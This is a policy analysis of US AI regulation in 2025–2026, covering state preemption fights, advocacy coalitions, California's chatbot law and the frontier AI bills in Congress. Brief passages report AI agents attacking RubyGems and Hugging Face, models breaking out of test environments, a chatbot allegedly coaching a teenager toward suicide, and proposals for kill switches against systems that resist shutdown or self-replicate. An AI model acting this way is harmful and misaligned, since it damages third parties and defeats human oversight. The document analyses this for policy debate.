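Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, hoping to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In *The Night Before Preemption* (November 2025), Leicht counts at least three initiatives in Congress. Leading the Future, an election fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to spend $10 million in three weeks. Leicht describes the opposing coalition as stretching from Bannon to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

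Since July, supporters of the ban had shifted their case towards a federal framework and competition with China, and spent less time attacking the states. But Leading the Future also mocked a major AI safety organisation as "the Germans", because a faulty feature on the social network X had misreported the organisation's location. This portrayed one opponent as foreign, but was useless against a coalition that included Bannon.

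Someone also leaked a draft executive order against state AI laws. Leicht thought its main purpose was to frighten Congress into acting, since the White House would have preferred a statute to years of litigation. If so, it failed, because Congress passed no preemption law. Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025.

Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC later said the same about the Federal Trade Commission, which had proposed a statement in July 2026 declaring that a law like Colorado's AI Act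 was "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation.

Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mostly on notices to consumers. The suits probably added to the pressure for a change, but they may not have been decisive, because the legislature had already amended the act once.

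The White House returned to Congress on 20 March 2026 with a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The following Monday, conservative groups launched the Alliance for a Better Future to campaign for tougher rules. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and it planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. It calls itself "pro-innovation" and "pro-family". Republicans who dislike unions and don't know about AI alignment could take its advice without joining another movement. The alliance also made the populists less dependent on Bannon, because Heritage and the family groups have their own staff and members.

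By December 2026, Congress still had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and Democrats were due to take over both chambers in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. The terms under discussion had also changed substantially. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had earlier backed a three-year freeze on some state laws, proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective, and a state law could be stricter than the federal one in one way and weaker in another, for example by requiring faster incident reports but no audits.

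### Leicht's case against the alliance

Leicht also opposed the moratorium's blanket approach, but he thinks safety advocates drew the wrong lesson from defeating it. His autumn 2025 essay *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* argues that it is easy to get child-safety groups and unions to reject a ten-year ban, because it "preempts everyone's favorite idea", but much harder to get them to support any particular law.

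Some members of the alliance would gain more than others from a bargain with Congress. Suppose Congress offered mandatory testing of frontier models in return for an end to state AI laws. A safety group would give up California's SB 53 and get something stronger. A child-safety group would give up state rules on chatbots, and a union would give up state limits on software that manages workers. In return, both would get tests of whether models can help people make biological weapons. The child-safety group and the union would be foolish to accept, however much they liked the safety group.

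Leicht also doubts that safety advocates can succeed by adding their proposals to their allies' bills. A child-safety bill, for example, might include a clause on testing frontier models. If a company or a wavering legislator demanded its removal, the child-safety groups would have to choose between keeping the clause and passing their bill. Leading the Future could exploit this by attacking only the frontier clause, which few voters would miss. Over time, the stronger allies might decide that safety groups attract opponents who are expensive to fight, and stop inviting them to meetings.

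Leicht instead proposed a deal between safety advocates and accelerationists, in which Congress would pass narrow but demanding rules for frontier developers and preempt a somewhat broader set of state laws. He wanted the talks to begin in private so that neither side would lose its allies if the talks failed. Safety groups with close allies could voice mild objections in public while telling legislators that they would not fight the deal. That might have worked for one bill, but unions and parents' groups would have had good reason never to trust those safety groups again.

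In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that resembled this trade, combining federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of some state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that had fought the 2025 moratorium, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the advertisements left out what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

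Leicht takes this as evidence that the alliance has begun to control its safety members. Most of its other members, he writes, "would never go for a deal that traded away preemption for narrow AI safety". The advertisements support his view, because a safety group was campaigning on its allies' concerns against a bill with real safety benefits. But safety groups could have had other reasons to reject the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Leicht also acknowledges that safety groups were betting on a better offer. He doubts that the draft would have passed even with their support.

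So far, waiting has helped the alliance on preemption. In 2025 Leicht warned that the midterms would make frontier legislation harder to pass, and argued that safety advocates should make a deal before then. Instead, the elections favoured the party more sympathetic to regulation, and Trahan moved from freezing state laws to protecting the stronger ones. That is a much better offer for the alliance than either the ten-year ban or the June draft. It doesn't refute Leicht, because Congress hasn't passed it and a president who wants light regulation could veto it. A disadvantage of waiting was that developers released much more capable models during that year without a federal safety law. Floor preemption also gives companies less relief from state laws, so they have less reason to accept new federal duties in return.

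### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The alliance's members appear able to agree on more than what to oppose. On 4 March 2026, many of the same kinds of groups published a list of demands, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Hardin (2026) announced for the Future of Life Institute in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. The endorsing organisations include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon also signed, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

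Dawn counts 34 principles in the declaration and lists five themes: human control of AI, the danger of concentrated power, the human experience, personal freedom and the responsibilities of companies. The first theme includes the safety camp's central demands, as reproduced on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' campaign site, *Say No To Reckless AI*. Under these demands, powerful systems would need an off-switch, and developers would not be allowed to build systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, or resist shutdown. Independent overseers would review a highly autonomous system before anyone develops it if it isn't obvious that people could control it. Governments would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

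This goes further than SB 1047 did, yet unions and churches signed it, which is good evidence that such groups will support more than their own narrow causes. They also had a common frame by then, which the opponents of the moratorium had lacked. The preamble describes a "race to replace" people as creators, carers, companions, workers and decision-makers. In this frame, the problem is replacement, the cause is companies racing to build AI, and the remedy is technology that people control. A teacher worried about her job, a pastor worried about the soul and a researcher who fears extinction can all accept this. In Benford and Snow's terms, the preamble bridges concerns that had belonged to separate organisations.

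The declaration does not test the harder part of Leicht's argument, which is about making concessions. Signing it did not require the teachers' union to give up a state law, or the Institute for Family Studies to accept a weaker rule on chatbots. It also left out details that allies usually fight over and that a law would have to settle: which officials decide when scientists have reached a consensus, which systems need review before development, and whether states can add their own requirements. Project Liberty Institute said in its endorsement that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work before they could become policy.

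The alliance continued after its launch. In September 2026, Axios reported that Bannon and Bernie Sanders would appear at a "pro-human" event with Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher. A separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 organisations on four continents, lists coordinating state, federal and international policy as one of its tasks. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. For Sabatier and Weible, members of an advocacy coalition must coordinate regularly, so this body could become one. A better test of Leicht's claim would be whether all the coalition's members support a bill that benefits some of them more than others.

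### The case for staying broad

Leicht presents the opposing view fairly in *The Flood*. Supporters of this view expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and think no Democrat can win a majority while fighting unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. In their view, safety advocates can either help the larger groups win and hope for support in return, or pass no legislation.

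Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation was more optimistic. He told Woolf that the fight against the moratorium had brought members of both parties into AI policy, and that they could go on to pass safeguards together. He cited as an example the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against sharing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It passed with wide support from both parties and an endorsement from Melania Trump.

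The act shows that people who disagree about nearly everything else can pass an AI law. But it dealt with one harm that hardly anyone defends, and no member of the alliance lost anything by supporting it. A frontier safety law that preempts state rules would be different. SB 53 is somewhat better evidence that a broad alliance helps, since unions and children's advocates supported a law about catastrophes. They could do so without giving anything up, because it left their other state laws alone. A broad alliance therefore seems to help most when a bill adds protection for one group without taking it from another, which is also the aim of floor preemption.

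Leicht also wants a broad movement, but he objects to running everything through one alliance with one strategy. To get 60 votes in the Senate, a bill needs supporters who can explain it to conservatives, moderates and the left, and he wants a separate safety organisation for each. He also thinks a small cluster of similar groups, all in the style of effective altruism, is easy to describe and attack. Opponents would find it harder to treat several groups as one camp if some were hawkish on security, others favoured free markets, and the groups sometimes opposed each other's bills. But legislators might then hear conflicting advice about the same bill and use the disagreement as a reason to wait.

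### A separate deal on chatbots

Common Sense Media, a large child-safety group, had opposed the moratorium along with other children's advocates, but that did not commit it to negotiating alongside them on other matters. In 2025 it co-sponsored a California bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October. Common Sense and OpenAI then each prepared a ballot measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's contained new bans.

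On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense announced a joint measure. Companies would have to identify young users, protect them from emotional manipulation and targeted advertising, give parents more control and pay for independent audits. Common Sense gave up an important provision from its own version that would have let families sue. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the joint measure left enforcement to California's attorney general.

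OpenAI and Common Sense Media both had something to gain from their partnership. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said a partner that parents and legislators trusted would help the company earn trust, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense, said he would use whatever route got protections for children into law. The partnership also avoided an expensive contest between two ballot measures that voters might have confused.

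Other advocates were furious. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California wrote to legislators, warning that the measure covered only "severe harms" and could shield companies from liability for children's emotional distress. John Bennett of CITED objected that Steyer had negotiated without the groups that had been lobbying with him. He also feared that if voters approved the measure, later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature.

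Common Sense and OpenAI dropped the measure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an official analysis from July, explains that legislators then built their own bill on its framework. Their bill restored what Common Sense had given up. The July version let children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, sue for damages, and public prosecutors could seek up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation. By default, a child could talk to a companion chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. CITED supported the bill, while the main business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it.

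OpenAI broke with those associations and told Newsom in a letter of 28 August that it "strongly supports" the bill (OpenAI, 2026). He signed it on 10 September. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits minors' time with chatbots, requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm, and exposes them to legal liability if they fail to act.

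The episode supports Leicht's view that members of a blocking alliance will make their own deals when they have something to trade. But the group that left and most of the allies it left behind worked on child safety, so a shared cause did not prevent the split. Common Sense obtained a framework and OpenAI's cooperation by negotiating alone, but its critics then helped pass a stronger law through the ordinary legislative process, which weakens the case for private deals. The negotiations and the legislative work probably both contributed to the outcome. The lawsuits and Raine's death had also made it much harder for OpenAI to oppose protections for children.

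Forlini reports that Anthropic also made a bargain, negotiating an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18. OpenAI had moved from sympathy with a federal moratorium to helping write a state law in about a year. But in September 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reported that while OpenAI's top strategist was promoting a state-by-state approach, an election fund supported by the company's president was paying for a campaign to preempt state laws.

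## Congress from the 2023 hearings to the 2026 frontier AI bills

Companies and campaigners fight over state laws partly because Congress has never passed a general law on AI safety. Senators began hearing witnesses on the subject in May 2023, and by December 2026 members of Congress had written several serious proposals. Those proposals include some of the witnesses' requests, but senators choose their own witnesses, so it is hard to tell who persuaded whom.

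### Who testified and what they asked for

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, held hearings on AI oversight on 16 May and 25 July 2023. Josh Hawley was the subcommittee's senior Republican. On 16 September 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing of another Judiciary subcommittee on harm from chatbots.

| Hearing | Witness | Camp or interest | Main requests |
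|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI company | Licences for the most capable models, with outside audits |
| May 2023 | Christina Montgomery, IBM | AI company | Rules for risky uses of AI, not for the technology itself |
| May 2023 | Gary Marcus | Scientist critical of the companies | A new agency and safety reviews before wide release |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI company with ties to AI safety | Testing and auditing of powerful models, and better security |
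| July 2023 | Yoshua Bengio | AI safety | National and international rules, and public safety research |
| July 2023 | Stuart Russell | AI safety | A regulator, and a kill switch for systems that hack other computers or copy themselves |
| September 2025 | Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine and an anonymous mother | Parents | Safeguards for minors and legal responsibility for companies |
| September 2025 | Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media | Child safety | Keeping companion chatbots away from minors |
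| September 2025 | Mitch Prinstein, American Psychological Association | Psychology | Research, protection for young users, and no chatbots posing as therapists |

The six witnesses at the two 2023 hearings were three company executives and three scientists. None came from a union, a civil-rights group or the ethics camp.

Senators' questions also influenced which AI risks the witnesses discussed. In May, Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, which was Blumenthal's own biggest long-term fear. Altman answered about jobs. In July, Amodei warned that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years, and Bengio and Russell talked about losing control of AI, which made it much harder to think the subject was unemployment.

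In September 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for an AI law. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have had to register with an independent oversight body, according to the text from Blumenthal's office. To get a licence, they would have needed programmes for managing risks, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and state attorneys general might have shared in enforcement.

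Licensing is the part of the framework most likely to have come from the witnesses, since both Altman and Marcus had pressed for an agency with authority over powerful models. Other parts had different origins. The framework would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to do that in June, after years of fighting social media companies. The framework also covered facial recognition, a long-standing concern of the ethics camp, although the camp had no witness at either hearing. A camp's absence from the hearings therefore doesn't prove that a proposal ignored its concerns.

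### Schumer's forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited a much wider range of people to nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. He kept reporters out, but his office published guests' written statements. The table lists some guests from each camp.

| Camp | Some of the guests | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg | Anything from a federal "referee" (Musk) to room for open models (Zuckerberg) |
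| Labour | Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union | A say for workers in how employers use AI |
| Civil rights and AI ethics | Maya Wiley, Deborah Raji, Janet Haven | Protection from discrimination, and outside scrutiny of systems already in use |
| AI safety | Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark, Malo Bourgon | Controls on the most capable systems, including international ones |
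| Opponents of heavy regulation | Marc Andreessen, Martin Casado, Andrew Ng | Freedom to build and to publish models |

At the opening forum, Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The question was broad enough that Musk and Zuckerberg could both say yes without agreeing on any specific rule.

Schumer also gave most subjects their own day or half day. One forum covered the workforce, another "high impact" uses such as lending and health care, and another "doomsday scenarios". Guests could make their own requests without bargaining over anyone else's. This resembles what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence, although the doomsday forum did include Haven and an AFL-CIO representative.

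In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap. Its firmest recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research, which nearly all the guests could accept. It left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees. Because the roadmap came out of consultations with such a broad guest list, it imposed few obligations and met little opposition.

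### Parents in 2025, and three bills

Raine testified about his late son Adam, after whom California later named its chatbot law. Garcia's son Sewell had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. Both parents named a victim, a product and a company in their testimony, which Bengio and Russell could not do in 2023 because the catastrophe they described had not happened.

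Six weeks later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make companies check users' ages. Torney and the parents had asked for similar measures. But Hawley was already interested in the subject, having opened an investigation of Meta's chatbots in August, a month before the hearing. The testimony probably helped him more in winning over colleagues and the public.

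On 29 September, less than two weeks after the parents testified, Hawley backed two other bills. The AI LEAD Act, with the Democrat Dick Durbin, also fits the subject of the hearing. It would let people sue AI developers much as they sue makers of defective products. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with Blumenthal, addresses a different subject. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems, and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying them without taking part in the testing.

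According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would receive formal risk reports, and the department would plan how to contain dangerous systems and use the test results to inform standards and licensing. If the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would also have to propose options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization". No parent or psychologist had asked for these measures, and the bill is much closer to what the scientists had requested in July 2023, two years and a great deal of AI progress earlier.

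The same two senators wrote about children and superintelligence within a month of each other, which counts against the idea that attention to one concern displaces attention to the other. The superintelligence bill would also have the department look for serious damage to civil liberties and labour markets, but it is less specific than the 2023 framework and has no licence for facial recognition.

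### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up his shares. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans, including Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who wanted a special session on AI.

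Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that companies and workers in his state had warned him for years about an "existential threat to humankind," and that he doubted everyone in Congress had been listening. His main argument is about social media, which he thinks Congress failed to regulate. He cites that failure as a reason not to trust AI companies to police themselves, an argument readers can accept without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

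A senior Democrat who leads the party on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is rare direct evidence of a legislator discounting a warning of extinction because it sounded too extreme. The member still supported a special committee on AI, because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject.

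Coxon's effect is hard to isolate because other alarming news came out in the same days. OpenAI's agents had attacked the software services RubyGems and Hugging Face. Hawley and Blumenthal cited those incidents, not Coxon's forecast, when they asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argue that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what such systems could do to computer networks. Senators who dismiss the risk of extinction could still support the bill because of the hacking threat.

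Several of the bills that gained attention in September also predated the panic. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Russell had asked the Senate for a kill switch on 25 July 2023. Coxon gave Lieu a reason to bring the bill up again, but can't have inspired it.

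The warnings also drew groups with other priorities into the debate on catastrophe. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders that called the risks from advanced AI "catastrophic and plausibly existential". Its signatories include AI safety groups, but also Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The letter leaves child chatbot rules for later, listing them among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". By signing, groups that usually put children or consumers first agreed to put frontier safety first on this occasion, without giving up any protections of their own.

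### Whether existing law is enough

Some critics on the left thought Congress was being rushed into acting on AI. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, call mass panic the worst setting for sound policy and ask why legislators don't simply use existing laws. They also make the cartel charge, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money so fast that a slowdown could help their finances.

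Existing law can do a good deal. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about safety, antitrust law already forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and victims can sue. On this view, extinction talk is a distraction because it makes officials feel they must wait for a new statute when they could open a case now.

The reply is that most of these laws apply after harm has occurred, and some fit AI agents badly. The attack on RubyGems is an example. Federal computer-crime law generally punishes people who break into a system knowingly or intentionally. If an AI agent breaks in and nobody at the developer told it to, prosecutors may have trouble finding anyone with the necessary intent. The victim could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the developer had been careless. The Federal Trade Commission has no general power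 to make a company test a model before releasing it.

So existing law is a reason to use prosecutors and regulators now, but not a good reason to do without new rules. The complaint about displacement is also weaker than the complaint about panic, because drafting a bill does not stop the trade commission from suing. Congress did not drop ordinary legal remedies either. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, on the same day that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for "catastrophic" risks.

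Wimbish and Dayen's point about enforcement also applies to new laws. If an administration will not use the powers it already has over AI companies, it may not use new ones either. A bill can partly guard against this by letting victims sue or leaving states free to act.

### Three bills for frontier models

Trahan and Obernolte introduced their FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a revised part of the draft they had published in June. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. The largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the commerce secretary could have ordered developers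 to suspend a model, even one they used only internally. In exchange, the bill would have barred states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits or incident reports.

That version attracted Republicans. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida among the sponsors, along with Obernolte and the Democrats Trahan and Scott Peters. Obernolte's office issued a release praising "a single, clear national standard", and Franklin liked that the bill covered only a handful of companies and left start-ups alone.

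Trahan has since revised the bill to let states keep stronger laws. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, the date Targeted News Service gives for his announcement. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Most of the comparison below comes from Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
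| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal or public use |
| Power to block dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

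All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, mainly because it deals with AI systems that help build better ones. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the computing power and other resources that go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, which addresses the problem of intent in the RubyGems case.

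Maloy, a Utah Republican, describes the same bill in much milder terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she wants companies to show "they've done their homework" and Utah to be free to set its own safeguards. Jacobs talks about models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and Beyer talks about experts' warnings. None of the three mentions extinction. This is practical frame bridging, since a voter could support the bill out of distrust of the companies, fear of hackers or respect for states' rights.

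Its weakness is that much of it would take effect slowly. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. For people who think the danger could arrive within a few years, 18 months is a large part of the time available.

The AI safety camp gets most of what it wants from these proposals. The ethics camp gets outside scrutiny of large models, but an employer's small program for ranking job applicants would fall outside rules written for frontier developers. The proposals don't obviously address labour's worries about lost jobs either. Parents might gain less than they expect from the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, because a child who talks to a chatbot is a user and may not count as a third party. Separate bills could cover all of these concerns, and California took this approach, but the groups left out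 of the frontier bill would then have little reason to use their influence on it.

The SAFE AI Act does well against the demands of the September letter, since it has binding standards, outside evaluation and a federal minimum. The revised FRONTIER Act fails the first demand because it sets no binding standards.

### A ban and a caucus

Senator Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to go much further than any of these bills. On 23 September he unveiled legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). He had already named Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, as his partner in the House. He has also called for a pause in advanced AI development. After the midterms he declared AI a national emergency.

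The ban meets the central demand of the safety camp's hardliners, and a powerful new department would suit the populists on the left. The ban offers little to people who want stronger tests and continued progress. A permanent federal ban would decide for every state whether superintelligence is allowed, whereas the three frontier bills set a minimum. Its drafters also have difficulty defining superintelligence, because the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".

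George Whitesides of California and Beyer, both Democrats, are launching the bipartisan House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran, and its approach is among the more cautious. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Whitesides rejects a choice between doing nothing and banning AI, and calls for "smart, targeted solutions". The caucus's name pairs safety with innovation so that a Republican can join without looking hostile to the industry.

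The caucus can share information and gather votes, but it can't send a bill to the floor. Each of its three founders also has a separate bill. Beyer has the SAFE AI Act, and Moran has the kill switch bill. Rep. Whitesides's office is promoting the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the government track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. The three bills are compatible, and the monitoring bill could supply evidence for the limits in the SAFE AI Act. Getting all three founders to prioritize one bill would be a useful early test of whether the caucus can enact legislation or will only discuss it.

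### Why agreement has not produced a law

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans wanted the government to set guardrails for AI. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that the matter was straightforward because "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". Three years earlier, everyone at Schumer's first AI forum had also raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI.

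Anthropic and its critics in the safety camp all favour federal regulation, but they oppose each other over the text of a law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. A legislator who counted Anthropic and these critics as one camp would miscount the support for both bills.

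State laws are the hardest part of the bargain. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act limited new state laws and had at least three Republican sponsors. Trahan sponsors the current version, which drops those limits, and is still negotiating with Obernolte. The lack of preemption may not be the only reason Obernolte hasn't signed on, because there was an election between the two versions and Trahan made other changes as well. Not all Republicans want preemption. Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Maloy chose a bill that leaves Utah free to act.

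In 2026, though, the most immediate obstacle was the Republican leadership. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, but warned against regulations that would "smother American innovation". The House then left for six weeks to campaign. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". That word may have pleased his supporters, but Johnson's control of the schedule was enough to stop a bill, however people described it.

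Democrats had less reason to compromise as the election approached. Joe Morelle of New York wanted AI to be a top priority "in the next Congress", when his party might control it. A bill passed in September would have needed Johnson's consent and probably some limit on state laws.

The Senate also moved slowly. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. In December, only one of the three main proposals was bipartisan, and it was in the House and had one Republican.

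Committees also protect their jurisdictions. The July FRONTIER Act went to both the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Lieu and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona have both proposed a special committee that could bring the work together, but some members object that it would clash with the committees they already sit on. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint House-Senate committee modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy.

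When Democrats take over both chambers in January, they will control the schedule, which removes Johnson as an obstacle but leaves the others. With 56 Senate seats, they would still need at least four Republican votes to pass most bills. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican from Kentucky, doubts that any majority will succeed. He told his followers that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it", meaning the technology companies that help pay for campaigns.

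Hawley is the most obvious of the four Republicans, since he has asked for tougher rules than most Democrats have. But his bill with Blumenthal assigns testing to the Energy Department, while the three main proposals assign it to Commerce. Two senators who agree that the government should test every frontier model would still have to settle which department does it.

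## Funding and election money by camp

In the 2026 elections, people with ties to AI companies paid for campaigns both for and against regulation, whereas Massie, in his remark, treated the technology companies as one donor with one interest. Foundations had divided earlier, with some funding AI safety and others funding AI ethics. Critics cite a group's donors to discredit it, because calling it a company's creation is easier than answering its arguments.

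### Separate donors for safety and ethics

A few donors who made their fortunes in technology fund much of the independent work on AI safety. Leclerc's *Closing the Gap* estimates that the field received $110 million to $130 million in outside funding in 2024, about 60 percent of it from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. But Leclerc's range for that grantmaker, $50 million to $63 million, implies a share of 38 to 57 percent, so "about half" is safer. Leclerc expected Open Philanthropy's grants for 2025 to exceed $130 million. The next largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has given about $152 million since 2019.

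AI ethics used to depend on smaller grants from universities, government agencies and many foundations. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Ford and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, which is less than Leclerc's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving. Leclerc calls the commitment about four times what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety in a year, but this compares a five-year total with one year's spending. The money also has to cover democracy, education, culture, work and security, so researchers who study biased software will probably get only part of it.

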